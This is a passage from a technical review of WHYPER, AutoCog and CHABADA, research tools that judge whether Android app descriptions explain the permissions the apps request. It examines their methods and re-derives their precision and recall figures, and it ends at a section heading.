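The paper has small errors and inconsistencies in some of these figures. It labels 82.8% and 81.5% as column averages, but they come from pooling the sentences for all three permissions, and the averages of the three rows would be 83.4% and 81.3%. Its summary of the evaluation gives 80.1% and 78.6% without explaining the difference. It also prints the precision for the microphone as 75.9%, but its counts give 75.3%, the figure that Enck and Xie (2016), two of the paper's authors, showed in their tutorial *Text Analytics for Security*. None of these discrepancies affects the comparison with keyword search.

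WHYPER's 97.3% accuracy means little because sentences that justify a permission are rare. A program that rejected every sentence would be 92.3% accurate, making 763 mistakes compared with WHYPER's 270.

These figures count sentences, but a user would see one verdict for each permission an app requests. WHYPER wrongly accepted at least one sentence in 109 of the 581 descriptions (18.8%) and missed at least one in 86 (14.8%). Many of these mistakes would not change the verdict. A wrongly accepted sentence matters only if the description has no real explanation elsewhere, and a missed sentence matters only if WHYPER accepts no other. The two percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of apps that would wrongly pass or wrongly trigger a warning. Pandita and colleagues did not report the actual numbers.

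### Comparison with keyword search

Pandita and colleagues compared WHYPER with a much simpler method, which searched for words from Android's own list of permissions and their synonyms. The keywords for contacts were "contact", "data", "number", "name" and "email". For the calendar they were "calendar", "event", "date", "month", "day" and "year", and for the microphone "record", "audio", "voice", "capture" and "microphone".

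The paper gives the differences between the two methods and some of the counts, from which the rest of this table follows.

| Permission | Precision, WHYPER | Precision, keywords | Recall, WHYPER | Recall, keywords | Wrongly accepted, WHYPER | Wrongly accepted, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| READ_CONTACTS | 91% | 41% | 79% | 78% | 18 | 265 |
| READ_CALENDAR | 84% | 44% | 85% | 84% | 47 | about 300 |
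| RECORD_AUDIO | 75% | 38% | 80% | 86% | 64 | 338 |
| All three | 83% | 41% | 82% | 83% | 129 | about 900 |

Keyword search found about nine more of the 763 permission sentences than WHYPER did, but it wrongly accepted seven times as many sentences. More than half the sentences it returned were not permission sentences.

Some sentences that misled the keyword search show what the stages of WHYPER contribute. One developer wrote "contact me if there is a bad translation", and the tree correctly made "contact" an action. Another directed readers to the web site of an app named Checkmark Calendar, and WHYPER treated "Checkmark Calendar" as a name, so "calendar" did not count as a resource. A third app promised to help with "learning numbers". WHYPER matched "numbers" to the phone numbers in an address book but rejected the sentence because "learning" is not among the actions for a phone number.

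The keyword baseline was weak, though. "Data", "name" and "day" occur in all kinds of sentences, and a person who had read a few dozen descriptions would probably have chosen better keywords. Pandita and colleagues argued against adding synonyms to the lists because this would produce even more wrong sentences, but they did not test shorter or more careful lists. The comparison shows that grammar helps a great deal when the keywords are crude, but how much it would add to good keywords is unknown.

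### Candles and ringtones

Most of WHYPER's false positives came from incorrect matches between actions. One app advertised "You can now turn recordings into ringtones." The feature works on sounds that already exist, so it does not need the microphone. WHYPER correctly matched "recordings" to the resource that RECORD_AUDIO protects and identified "turn" as the action applied to it. It then compared "turn" with "start", which the documentation lists as an action an app can perform on a recording, and WordNet's similarity score for the two words was 93.3%. The words are close in some uses, such as turning on or starting a machine, but a general dictionary does not distinguish those uses from turning a recording into a ringtone. Pandita and colleagues suggested replacing WordNet with dictionaries for particular subjects.

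WHYPER made the opposite mistake when its graph had gaps. It missed the sentence "Blow into the mic to extinguish the flame like a real candle", which describes a game that has to listen for the player's breath. WHYPER recognised "mic" as the microphone and "blow into" as the action, but nothing in the documentation connects blowing with recording. The documentation covers how to start and stop a recording and leaves the reasons for making one to the programmer. A human reader can see why a candle app would use the microphone without consulting it.

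To see how much such gaps mattered, the researchers looked through the sentences WHYPER had missed for RECORD_AUDIO and added two pairs to the graph, "microphone" with "blow into" and "call" with "record". Recall for that permission went from 6.6 points below keyword search to 0.6 points above it, a gain of about 18 sentences out of 245. This put WHYPER's recall about one point ahead over all three permissions without reducing its advantage in precision.

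They rightly left this improvement out of their main results, since they had chosen the pairs by reading the test sentences. It does show that a few missing phrases can account for a large share of the errors, and that somebody has to supply them. They proposed collecting more from user comments and forums, and Xie still listed this among the open challenges in 2016.

Parsing errors caused mistakes of both kinds. The best programs of the time labelled parts of speech with about 97% accuracy and phrases with about 90%, but those figures came from tests on well-written news articles. One app's description called it a "pregnancy calendar" in a single sentence with many clauses, stray commas and missing spaces. The parser could not handle the sentence, so WHYPER missed that the app would show the mother's appointments. Another description listed dozens of sample voice commands in quotation marks.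 The first stage joined them into one very long sentence, and WHYPER missed "Add reminder", which pointed to the calendar. Pandita and colleagues expected general progress in language processing to remove many such errors, though better parsing would not have helped with the candle example.

### Permissions that descriptions do not explain

Pandita and colleagues thought WHYPER would do about as well on other permissions that protect something ordinary users understand, such as text messages, phone calls, call logs, browser history and accounts, but they did not test this. They also named cases where they expected it to do badly.

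The WHYPER paper predicted that a semantic graph for the Internet permission would be largely useless, because nearly every app goes online and hardly any developer explains why.

Location and phone identifiers were harder to handle. Earlier studies had found many apps leaking both without their users' knowledge, often for advertising or to collect statistics. WHYPER would warn about a great many of these apps, and the warnings would be correct in that the descriptions do not explain the access. Pandita and colleagues thought developers should state in the description that an app uses location for advertising. But they advised stores to begin with less contentious permissions and see how developers reacted, which would postpone the warnings users had most reason to want.

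Some apps rely on launching other apps. The developer of Navigation2GO, for example, described it as an easy way to launch Google Maps Navigation. Pandita and colleagues held that such an app needs the permissions of the app it launches. WHYPER did not handle these cases, and they planned a deeper analysis of sentences to recognise them. Their premise is doubtful for Android, where an app that opens the phone's camera app does not need the camera permission itself. But if a developer wrongly requested location for an app that only launches a navigation app, the description would not explain the request. WHYPER would correctly warn that the explanation was missing, and the warning would also happen to flag a permission the app did not need.

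If stores required apps to explain their permissions, descriptions would grow longer, and users who had ignored a list of permissions might ignore the extra text too. The researchers planned to try using different coloured icons for explained and unexplained permissions.

WHYPER did not extend to other permissions as well as its developers had expected. Chen, Qu and Rastogi (2015) reported a retest on ten permissions in which its precision was 85.5% but its recall, counted by description, was only 66.5%. The retest appears in *System And Method For Determining Description-to-permission Fidelity In Mobile Applications*, their patent application for a rival tool named AutoCog.

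## AutoCog: learning which phrases go with which permissions, 2014

A tool that takes its vocabulary from API documentation can recognise only what the documentation covers. The functions that Android's storage permission protects only manage downloads, so a semantic graph built from them has no entry for saving a photo. RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED, which lets an app start when the phone starts, protects no functions, so WHYPER could produce no results for it.

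*AutoCog* (Qu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) took its vocabulary from the app store instead. Each app's page pairs a description with a list of permissions, so a store holds many examples of what developers write when they request a given permission. If apps that mention scanning barcodes nearly always request the camera, the phrase can count as an explanation for the camera, whether or not the documentation mentions it. Like WHYPER, AutoCog checks whether a description justifies a permission. It also marks the sentences that do, and labels the permission "questionable" if it finds none.

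In August 2013 the researchers collected 61,268 popular and new apps from all 26 categories of Google's store. They began with 36 permissions whose risks worried users most and dropped seven that ordinary apps cannot hold. They kept only the 14 most requested of the remaining 29, because testing each permission would require people to read many descriptions. After removing apps that requested none of the 14 or had no English description, they had 37,845 apps for training.

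### Phrase pairs

AutoCog splits a description into sentences and parses them with the Stanford Parser, much as WHYPER does. For each noun phrase, it then records the words the phrase depends on. Qu and colleagues called these words the phrase's "np-counterpart", though "context words" is plainer. From "Search for a place near your location as well as on interactive maps", AutoCog extracts ⟨search, place⟩, ⟨search, location⟩, ⟨place, location⟩, ⟨your, location⟩ and ⟨search, interactive map⟩, among others.

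The context word can be a verb, as in ⟨scan, barcode⟩, another noun, as in ⟨scanner, barcode⟩, or a possessive, as in ⟨your, camera⟩. WHYPER required an action, so it had trouble with noun pairs. It missed "5 calendar views (day, week, month, year, list)" because the parser labelled "views" as a noun. AutoCog accepted the sentence because it had learned ⟨view, calendar⟩.

AutoCog then removes common words such as "the", removes the names of people, places and companies, and reduces the remaining words to their dictionary forms.

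### Relatedness through Wikipedia

Developers express the same idea in many ways ("contact list", "address book", "friends"), so AutoCog uses explicit semantic analysis (ESA) to measure how close two phrases are in meaning. This existing method treats each Wikipedia article as a concept and turns a phrase into a list of numbers, one per article, that show how strongly the phrase's words are associated with that article. The relatedness of two phrases is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if no article is associated with both phrases.

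Suppose Wikipedia had only three articles, on cartography, travel and music. If "map" had the weights (4, 3, 0) and "route" had (3, 4, 0), their relatedness would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "concert tour" had (0, 3, 4), its relatedness to "map" would be 9 / 25 = 0.36.

WHYPER used the dictionary WordNet for this job, which led it to confuse "turn" with "start" in the ringtone example. Qu's group preferred ESA because WordNet compares single words, cannot use the surrounding words to choose between senses, and gives no weights. For example, WHYPER found "event" and "save" in the sentence "Saving event attendance status now works on" a new Android version, and wrongly accepted it as an explanation for the calendar permission. AutoCog compared the whole phrase "event attendance status" with "event" and found them too far apart in meaning.

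The 37,845 descriptions contained 302,739 different noun phrases, and comparing every pair would have taken about 46 billion calculations. The researchers therefore trained only on single nouns, noun-noun pairs, and adjective-noun pairs, which together made up 85% of the extracted noun phrases. They also dropped phrases that occurred in 15 or fewer descriptions. This left 9,428 phrases and about 44 million comparisons. AutoCog groups each phrase with those that score above 0.67 against it. For example, the group for "map" includes "map view" at 0.96 and "interactive map" at 0.89.

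### Scoring a phrase against a permission

The next step ranks the noun phrases for each permission. A plain count of how often phrase and permission occur together would favour words such as "game" that occur everywhere, so the scores compare each count with an average. They start from three totals:

- MP covers the apps that request the permission and have the phrase, or a related one, in their description. An app adds 1 if the phrase itself occurs. If only related phrases occur, it adds the highest of their relatedness scores.
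- MMP is the same sum over the apps that do not request the permission.
- MMNP is the number of apps that request the permission but have neither the phrase nor a related one.

The first score measures how much the phrase raises the probability of the permission:

PR = MP / (MP + MMP)

INCPR = (PR − AVGPR) / AVGPR

AVGPR is the share of all apps that request the permission. The second score reverses the question and measures how much the permission raises the probability of the phrase:

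NPR = MP / (MP + MMNP)

INCNP = (NPR − AVGNP) / AVGNP

AVGNP is the average, over all apps, of the weight each one has for the phrase (1, a relatedness score, or 0). The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

Q = 2 · INCPR · INCNP / (INCPR + INCNP)

Take an invented collection of 1,000 apps and ignore related phrases for the moment.

| | Requests the camera | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
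| "Barcode" in the description | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| No "barcode" | 136 | 824 | 960 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

PR is 34 / 40 = 0.85 and AVGPR is 0.17, so INCPR is 0.85 / 0.17 − 1 = 4. NPR is 34 / 170 = 0.2 and AVGNP is 0.04, so INCNP is 0.2 / 0.04 − 1 = 4. Q is therefore also 4.

The two scores are equal for any numbers in the table. If *a* apps have both the phrase and the permission, *b* have the phrase, *c* have the permission and there are *M* apps in all, then PR / AVGPR = (a/b) / (c/M) and NPR / AVGNP = (a/c) / (b/M). Both equal aM / bc. This ratio, which data miners call lift, is how many times as likely the permission is among apps with the phrase as among all apps. With unweighted counts, INCPR, INCNP and Q are therefore all lift minus one, and the second score adds no information.

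Related phrases make INCPR and INCNP differ slightly. Suppose 20 more of the descriptions mention "QR code", with a relatedness of 0.8 to "barcode", and 12 of those apps request the camera. MP becomes 34 + 12 × 0.8 = 43.6, MMP becomes 6 + 8 × 0.8 = 12.4 and MMNP falls to 124. INCPR is now 3.58, INCNP 3.65 and their harmonic mean, Q, 3.61. The two scores differ only because MMNP counts whole apps while MP discounts those that use a related phrase. Qu and colleagues meant Q to judge a phrase on both scores, but it gives nearly the same ranking as INCPR alone.

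AutoCog throws out any phrase with a negative score and keeps the 500 highest-scoring for each permission. The researchers chose 500 after looking at how the scores were distributed; a longer list would have slowed the later matching.

Lift is less informative for a permission that most apps request. READ_CALENDAR occurs in 2.2% of the 37,845 apps, so a phrase found only in apps that request it would have a Q of about 45. The storage permission occurs in 80.3%, so a phrase found only in apps that request it would have a Q of at most about 0.25 on unweighted counts, which makes it hard to distinguish phrases that explain storage from unrelated ones.

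### Adding the context and deciding

A noun phrase alone can mislead. One developer explained that an app had to see which other apps were running because its user might be in "another app like Google Maps". The sentence contains a word related to "map", but it does not explain why an app would need a location permission.

AutoCog therefore goes back to the descriptions and pairs each of the 500 phrases, and related phrases, with the context words that accompany them. It keeps a pair for a permission if the pair occurs in enough descriptions and a large enough share of those apps request the permission. For the camera, this meant more than three descriptions and more than 80% of the apps. In the barcode example, suppose ⟨scan, barcode⟩ occurs in 25 descriptions and 23 of those apps request the camera, while ⟨type, barcode⟩ occurs in five and two of those apps request it. AutoCog would keep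 the first pair and drop the second.

The minimum share ranged from 80% to 95% and the minimum number from one to nine, depending on the permission. The researchers chose both by trying different values on a small set of descriptions that people had labelled, so the training relied partly on human judgment. For storage, the share had to exceed 87%, but 80% of all apps request storage anyway. If ten apps are picked at random from the collection, nine or more will request storage about 38% of the time, so a pair unrelated to storage that occurred in ten descriptions would have a fair chance of passing this test, provided its noun had already made the top 500.

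To classify a new description, AutoCog extracts the pairs from each sentence and compares them with the pairs it has kept for the permission. It doesn't need the permission lists of other apps. A match requires a relatedness above 0.8 between the context words and above 0.67 between the noun phrases. Qu's group set the noun-phrase threshold lower because noun phrases vary more in length and word order. One matching pair is enough to accept the sentence, and one accepted sentence is enough to justify the permission. The check took less than 4.5 seconds on average for each of the 11 permissions the group timed.

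Many of the learned pairs would be hard to derive from documentation. For the camera they include ⟨deposit, check⟩, from banking apps that photograph cheques. For the microphone they include ⟨blow, microphone⟩, so AutoCog accepted the candle sentence that WHYPER had missed. But AutoCog also missed sentences that WHYPER found, such as "Ability to navigate to a Contact if that Contact has address information", which explains why an app needs READ_CONTACTS. The pair ⟨navigate, contact⟩ was too rare in the training data for AutoCog to keep.

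### Results on eleven permissions

Qu and colleagues compared AutoCog's answers with the judgments of human readers on whether each description revealed the permission. They used 150 descriptions for most permissions and between 190 and 200 for the three permissions that WHYPER's developers had tested. A positive here is a description that AutoCog accepts as justifying the permission.

| Permission | Apps requesting it | Descriptions that reveal it | AutoCog precision | AutoCog recall | WHYPER precision | WHYPER recall |
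|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECORD_AUDIO | 11.1% | 64.0% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% | 82.0% |
| READ_CONTACTS | 13.7% | 56.8% | 95.2% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| CAMERA | 17.3% | 48.7% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 86.7% | 35.6% |
| WRITE_SETTINGS | 8.1% | 44.7% | 90.3% | 97.0% | 71.1% | 88.1% |
| READ_CALENDAR | 2.2% | 43.6% | 94.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 91.8% |
| WRITE_CONTACTS | 5.7% | 42.0% | 93.4% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
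| ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION | 42.9% | 40.7% | 95.0% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 50.8% |
| WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | 80.3% | 38.7% | 89.8% | 91.4% | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED | 26.2% | 37.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% | no result | no result |
| ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION | 42.2% | 35.3% | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.6% | 52.8% |
| GET_ACCOUNTS | 32.4% | 26.0% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 23.1% |
| CALL_PHONE | 8.3% | 10.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
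| READ_CALL_LOG | 7.6% | 6.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GET_TASKS | 16.4% | 2.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Overall | | | 92.6% | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |

The overall figures pool all the descriptions, 1,785 for AutoCog's eleven permissions and 1,635 for WHYPER's ten. Leaving RECEIVE_BOOT_COMPLETED out of AutoCog's figures too barely changes them, giving 92.9% precision and 92.1% recall.

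AutoCog outperforms WHYPER mostly in recall, and mostly on permissions that WHYPER's developers had never tried. On the three permissions they had tried, WHYPER's pooled recall was 84.7% and AutoCog's was 91.9%. On the other seven, WHYPER's fell to 52.4%, while AutoCog's was 92.3%. WHYPER did well where the documentation was rich. For WRITE_SETTINGS, the documented functions suggest pairs such as ⟨enable, bluetooth⟩ and ⟨set, sound⟩. It did badly on the camera, storage, location and accounts, because the documentation doesn't mention uses that developers describe, such as scanning barcodes, finding petrol stations or logging in through Facebook. The AutoCog paper reports higher precision and recall than WHYPER whether or not the documentation was suitable, but WHYPER had slightly higher precision on the precise location permission, where one of its 32 acceptances was wrong, compared with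 three of AutoCog's 60.

AutoCog's storage result suggests that chance pairs did only limited harm. Its precision there was less than three points below the overall figure.

### Sentences and whole descriptions

Pandita and colleagues reported 82.8% precision and 81.5% recall for WHYPER. These figures are not directly comparable with AutoCog's 92.6% precision and 92.0% recall, because WHYPER's were calculated over sentences and AutoCog's over descriptions.

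Many errors on single sentences don't change the verdict on a description, but one error can be enough to make it wrong. If none of a description's 20 sentences explains the permission and the tool wrongly accepts one, it has classified 19 sentences correctly but the description incorrectly. Qu's group evaluated whole descriptions because a person works out the need for a permission from the full text.

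WHYPER's precision for the microphone was 75.3% when its developers counted sentences and 91.3% when Qu's group counted descriptions. Many of the sentences it wrongly accepted probably came from descriptions that properly explained the microphone use elsewhere. For contacts, the two precision figures are almost the same.

The WHYPER paper gave only upper limits on the share of wrong verdicts, 18.8% for wrongly passing an app and 14.8% for wrongly rejecting one. In the retest's count of whole descriptions for the same three permissions, WHYPER wrongly passed 34 of 585 (5.8%) and wrongly rejected 49 (8.4%). The comparison is approximate because different people read the descriptions. Qu's group acknowledged that judging whether a description implies a permission is subjective.

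### Hidden permissions

The microphone and contacts were the only permissions that readers found explained in more than half of the descriptions. The lowest rates were 10% for CALL_PHONE, 6% for READ_CALL_LOG and 2% for GET_TASKS, which lets an app see what other apps are running. Qu and colleagues called these three permissions "hidden". They left them out of the evaluation because too few descriptions explained them for AutoCog to learn from.

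WHYPER's developers had expected phone calls and call logs to be about as easy as contacts. Users may understand these permissions well, but app developers still do not write about them. Users have good reason to care about two of the three, since one can cost them money and another exposes whom they have called.

Dropping the three permissions had little effect on overall precision and recall. If each had a sample of 150 descriptions, only about 27 in all explained the permissions. Had AutoCog missed every one, its overall recall would have fallen from 92.0% to 89.0%. Including GET_TASKS would probably have lowered precision more in that permission's row than in the total. The researchers reported that AutoCog found the permission explained in 18% of the apps, while human readers found it in 2%. Even if AutoCog had caught every case the readers found, its precision for GET_TASKS would have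 been only 2 in 18, or 11%. Adding those 150 descriptions would have lowered overall precision only to about 90%.

The headline result therefore describes permissions that developers explain fairly often. Even if it had included the others, a pooled average would have hidden the failure on them. Users shown AutoCog's verdicts would have seen GET_TASKS marked as explained by the description about nine times as often as human readers thought it was.

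### Learning need from what others request

AutoCog learns from the permissions that apps declare, so it also learns from over-privileged apps. If developers of one kind of app habitually request a permission they do not need, AutoCog will learn to treat the words that describe such apps as an explanation for that permission.

Qu and colleagues gave two examples of how AutoCog may learn to link a phrase to a permission that the phrase does not directly explain. Because many apps that mention VoIP (calls over the internet) request the microphone, AutoCog classified "Mumble is a VoIP based communication system" as an explanation for that permission, although the readers did not. Similarly, if many antivirus apps request GET_TASKS, AutoCog may treat the word "antivirus" as a reason for it.

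Neither example is very damaging. Somebody who knows what VoIP is would expect a VoIP app to use the microphone, and an antivirus program plausibly has a use for the list of running apps. The researchers replied that such links might even be an advantage, because AutoCog could detect implicit relationships that human readers miss. They cited the 18% against 2% for GET_TASKS as support.

The reply is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evaluation, because AutoCog's 92.6% was measured against the judgments of the same human readers. If they overlooked many valid explanations, that figure measures agreement with an unreliable standard, and if they were reliable, most of the extra GET_TASKS cases are errors. Description-to-permission fidelity also concerns what a reader can gather from the text. The readers had technical backgrounds, and Qu's group expected them to notice implicit relationships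 that average users would overlook, so a link that even they missed would not have told an ordinary user much.

Suppose, in a less favourable example, that 60 descriptions contain ⟨turn on, flashlight⟩, and 54 of those apps request precise location because they carry the same kind of advertising library. That is 90%, above the 85% minimum for precise location, and 60 is far above the minimum count. If "flashlight" were among the top 500 phrases for location, AutoCog would report that a flashlight app's description explains its request for the user's location. Removing permissions that an app's code never uses, as Stowaway could, would not help, because the advertising library does use the location. AutoCog becomes less likely to flag an unnecessary permission as more apps in a category request it.

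The 80% minimum share limits the effect of over-privileged apps. Over-privilege scattered across 30% of apps would rarely push a pair past that minimum, so the danger is in categories where nearly every app asks for the same unnecessary permission. On the eleven tested permissions, the readers rejected only 58 of the 786 descriptions that AutoCog accepted, and bad parsing caused some of those errors. But some of the learned pairs look more like developers' habits than real needs. One pair for READ_CONTACTS is ⟨beat, facebook friend⟩, presumably from games, and a game can get a player's list of friends from Facebook without reading the phone's address book.

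*Android Security using NLP Techniques* rated AutoCog much better than WHYPER but listed the same weakness as its drawback. Yu, Luo and colleagues objected to a different use of declared permissions. They argued that AutoCog and WHYPER treat an app's list of permissions as evidence of its behaviour, but developers claim permissions that their apps never use, so a questionable permission may correspond to nothing the app does.

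Qu's group also planned a phone app that would show AutoCog's result whenever the user installed another app. Users could select a sentence in the description and the permission they thought it revealed, and the server would use their answers to improve the model. The model would have learned from users' judgments as well as developers' permission requests.

### The measurement on 45,811 apps

Qu and colleagues also ran AutoCog on 45,811 apps to see how well descriptions across the store explained permissions. They concluded that low description-to-permission fidelity was a severe problem. In *Assessing Mobile Application Privacy*, Marono, Silva and colleagues (2023) reported that more than 90% of apps have descriptions that do not make clear why they use their permissions. They attributed the figure jointly to WHYPER, AutoCog and two later tools, ASPG and ACODE.

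The shares in the table make a number of that size almost inevitable. Readers found explanations in 44% of the descriptions they judged for the eleven permissions. If explanations were independent of each other, an app that requested three such permissions would explain all of them only about 9% of the time. Storage alone would leave about half of the apps with at least one questionable permission, since 80% of the training apps requested it and 39% of the sampled descriptions explained it.

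Most of these apps are probably harmless. Marono and colleagues pointed out that developers typically write a single paragraph without technical detail, and Yu and colleagues noted that Google limits the description's length. A store that warned about every questionable permission would have put warnings on nearly every app, and users would probably have ignored them as they ignored the permission list.

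## CHABADA: comparing an app's behaviour with that of similarly described apps, 2014

CHABADA uses an app's description to find other apps on the same subjects, then checks whether the app uses the phone as those apps do. Weather apps commonly read the user's location, so a weather app that does this passes even if its description never mentions location. One that sends text messages stands out because weather apps rarely do so.

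Gorla and colleagues chose this approach because they could not list bad behaviour in advance. Sending a text to a premium-rate number looks like fraud, but on Android it was also a legitimate way to pay for extra features in a game. WhatsApp sent its users' contacts to a server when it started up. Whether such behaviour is acceptable depends on the kind of app, so the researchers judged each app against others of its kind. An app that CHABADA flags is therefore suspect.

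### From descriptions to clusters

In the winter and spring of 2013 the researchers repeatedly downloaded the 150 most popular free apps in each of the store's 30 categories. Because the rankings changed between runs, they collected 32,136 apps. They deleted text that was not in English, removed common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to stems, so that "play", "player" and "playing" all became "plai". Then they dropped apps whose descriptions had fewer than ten words left and apps that called no function protected by a permission, which left 22,521 apps.

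Gorla's group identified the topics of each description with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities, and estimates both from the texts alone. People name the topics afterwards. The group set the number of topics to 30, to match the store's categories, and gave the name "navigation and travel" to a topic with stems such as "map", "gps", "navig" and "travel". An app could belong to at most four topics, and a topic counted only if its share was at least 5%.

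According to its description, the restaurant guide London Restaurants & Pubs + found places to eat by type of food, showed them on a map and gave driving, cycling and walking directions. LDA assigned the description 59.8% to the topic "navigation and travel", 19.9% to "food and recipes" and 14.0% to "travel".

The next step uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to group apps with similar topic mixtures. It treats each app's topic shares as the coordinates of a point. If one app is 60% topic 1 and 40% topic 2, and another is 50% topic 1, 30% topic 2 and 20% topic 4, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.24. A third app with 40% topic 3 and 60% topic 4 is 1.02 away from the first, so k-means would put the first two together. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each app to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its apps, and repeats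 the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

To choose the number of clusters, Gorla's group tried values up to 120 and compared the results by their silhouette, a measure of how well each app fits its cluster. If *a* is an app's average distance to the others in its own cluster and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. A value near 1 means a good fit, and a value near −1 means the app belongs in another cluster. The average silhouette was highest with 32 clusters.

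Some clusters matched none of the store's categories. One held 823 apps about Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and other connections, and another held 380 apps that did little except display advertisements. London Restaurants went into the navigation and travel cluster with 1,272 others.

### Outliers within a cluster

CHABADA describes an app's behaviour by the sensitive APIs in its code. These are functions that require a permission, and the researchers identified them with Felt's map. CHABADA counts a function only if the app's manifest declares the permission for it. Gorla and colleagues wrote that this removes calls made by third-party libraries, but it can remove only those for which the app has no permission. If a developer has declared the permissions an advertising library needs, the library's calls count as the app's own.

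CHABADA examines functions rather than permissions, partly because many apps request permissions they never use, and partly because one permission can cover several functions of very different importance.

CHABADA uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns from examples of one kind, whereas most classifiers learn from labelled examples of both good and bad cases. It represents each app as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every sensitive function the app's code calls. The algorithm maps these rows into a space with many more dimensions and finds the plane that best separates them from the origin. In effect, it draws a boundary around the usual combinations of functions in the cluster. Apps beyond the boundary are outliers, and CHABADA ranks them by their distance from it.

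The London Restaurants app called 18 sensitive functions. Fifteen of them, such as those that checked the network connection or found the phone's position, were normal in its cluster of navigation and travel apps. The other three read the phone's identifier, its telephone number and the user's list of accounts. These were uncommon in the cluster, so CHABADA marked the app as an outlier.

Gorla's group thought that if London Restaurants had been open about its data collection, it would have been placed in the advertisements cluster, where its behaviour would have been normal. But it would probably have stayed among the travel apps and remained an outlier. Descriptions in the advertisements cluster were 97% about advertising and policies, and one sentence about data collection would hardly have outweighed a page about food and maps.

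### A manual check of 160 apps

To check whether outliers were suspicious, the researchers took the top five from each of the 32 clusters. One of them read each app's description, listed the functions the app used and inspected its code. They classed an app as malicious if it did something unadvertised against its user's interests, and as dubious if the unadvertised behaviour was not necessarily harmful. Yahoo! Mail, for example, could send text messages for no stated reason.

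| Verdict | Apps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 42 | 26% |
| Dubious | 20 | 13% |
| Benign | 98 | 61% |

Many of the malicious apps contained advertising libraries that collected phone numbers, locations and email addresses. The advertising companies paid the developers for this data. Several were mosquito repellent apps, including one named "Mosquito Repellent – No Ads".

The results varied widely between clusters. The top five outliers among the advertisement apps were all malicious, but in six clusters, including music and language, all five were benign. The navigation and travel cluster had one dubious app and no malicious ones in its top five, so London Restaurants was either the dubious app or not in the top five.

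One person judged each app, taking between two and five minutes. Gorla and colleagues acknowledged the risk of bias and published their data so that others could check it. Many of the apps had disappeared from the store after users reported them as malicious, which gives the verdicts some outside support. The lack of a random sample for comparison is a more serious problem. Data-collecting libraries were common in free apps, so any sample would have included some malicious or dubious apps, and it is unclear how much the ranking helped in finding the 39% that were.

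### The malware test

The second test did have a comparison group. It started with more than 1,200 known malicious Android apps, which came without descriptions. Many were altered copies of legitimate apps, so the researchers looked up the originals in Google's store and used their descriptions. This gave them English descriptions for 172 of the malicious apps.

For each cluster, they trained a classifier on 90% of the presumably benign apps, leaving out the 42 they had judged malicious. They then tested it on the remaining 10% together with the known malware, and repeated this ten times with a different tenth each time. The training data contained no known malware, so the test simulated a new kind of attack.

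The researchers repeated the test with Google's store categories in place of the clusters, and again with all apps in a single group. The counts below are averages over the runs. Precision is the share of flagged apps that were malware, calculated from these averages.

| Apps compared within | Malware caught, of 172 | Benign apps flagged, of about 2,238 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic clusters | 96.5 (56%) | 353.9 (16%) | 21% |
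| Store categories | 81.6 (47%) | 356.9 (16%) | 19% |
| One group | 41 (24%) | 334.9 (15%) | 11% |

Comparing apps with similar ones clearly helped, but the comparison with the single-group run makes the benefit look larger than it was. The classifier in that run also had to handle the words of the descriptions, so the lack of clusters was not the only difference. The advantage over the store's own categories was about 15 apps out of 172.

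With topic clusters, CHABADA flagged about 450 apps, of which 96.5 were malware. That is a precision of 21%, so nearly four out of five warnings were false. Precision was low because only 7% of the tested apps were malicious. Even a modest error rate on the many benign apps produced more warnings than a good detection rate on the few malicious ones. In a sample that was half malware, the same detection and error rates would give a precision of 78%.

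Precision in a store would be lower than 21%, because each run tested all the malware but only a tenth of the benign apps. With all the benign apps included, CHABADA would have raised about 3,540 false alarms while catching the same 96.5 malicious apps, a precision of under 3%. Gorla and colleagues intended it to complement detectors that recognise known malware, but a store that used it this way would need people to inspect a great many benign apps.

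### What counts as normal

CHABADA treats whatever is common in a cluster as normal, so it can flag an app for behaving well. The "money" cluster contained several apps whose advertising libraries collected sensitive information. CHABADA flagged two poker games in the cluster, Mr. Will's Stud Poker and Mr. Will's Draw Poker, because they did not collect any. The classifier measures difference in either direction, so an app can be an outlier for doing less than other apps in its cluster.

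CHABADA also flagged SoundCloud, a music service whose app lets users record and share sound. The app's description mentioned this, and a tool like WHYPER could have accepted that sentence as a reason to use the microphone. But CHABADA uses the description only to choose a cluster. It put SoundCloud in the "sharing" cluster, whose main topic consists of word stems such as "email", "facebook", "twitter" and "rate", which could appear in almost any app's description. Few of the other 1,452 apps in the cluster had a reason to record audio.

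CHABADA put some apps in the wrong cluster. It grouped SlideIT, a keyboard, with language-learning apps because more than half of SlideIT's description listed the languages it supported. It grouped Hamster Life, a pet-training game, with religious wallpapers.

Gorla and colleagues conceded that CHABADA can detect only whether behaviour is common, not whether it is good. They assumed that what most apps in a well-maintained store do is what most users would consider legitimate. The malware they found in Google's store, which they described as worrying, weakens this assumption. AutoCog has a similar problem, because it learns what apps need from what other developers request.

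The sample contained only free apps, which often depend on advertising. The researchers expected paid apps to be benign and argued that adding them would move the norm away from the behaviour of malware, which made their results conservative. That may be right for the detection rate, but it also implies that the norm they used had shifted towards data collection.

CHABADA reads an app's code without running it, so it can miss calls that the app assembles while running and count calls that the app never makes. The researchers replied that an app's attempts to hide its behaviour might themselves make it an outlier. The method also relied on Felt's map, which was two years old by then.

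### The improved version

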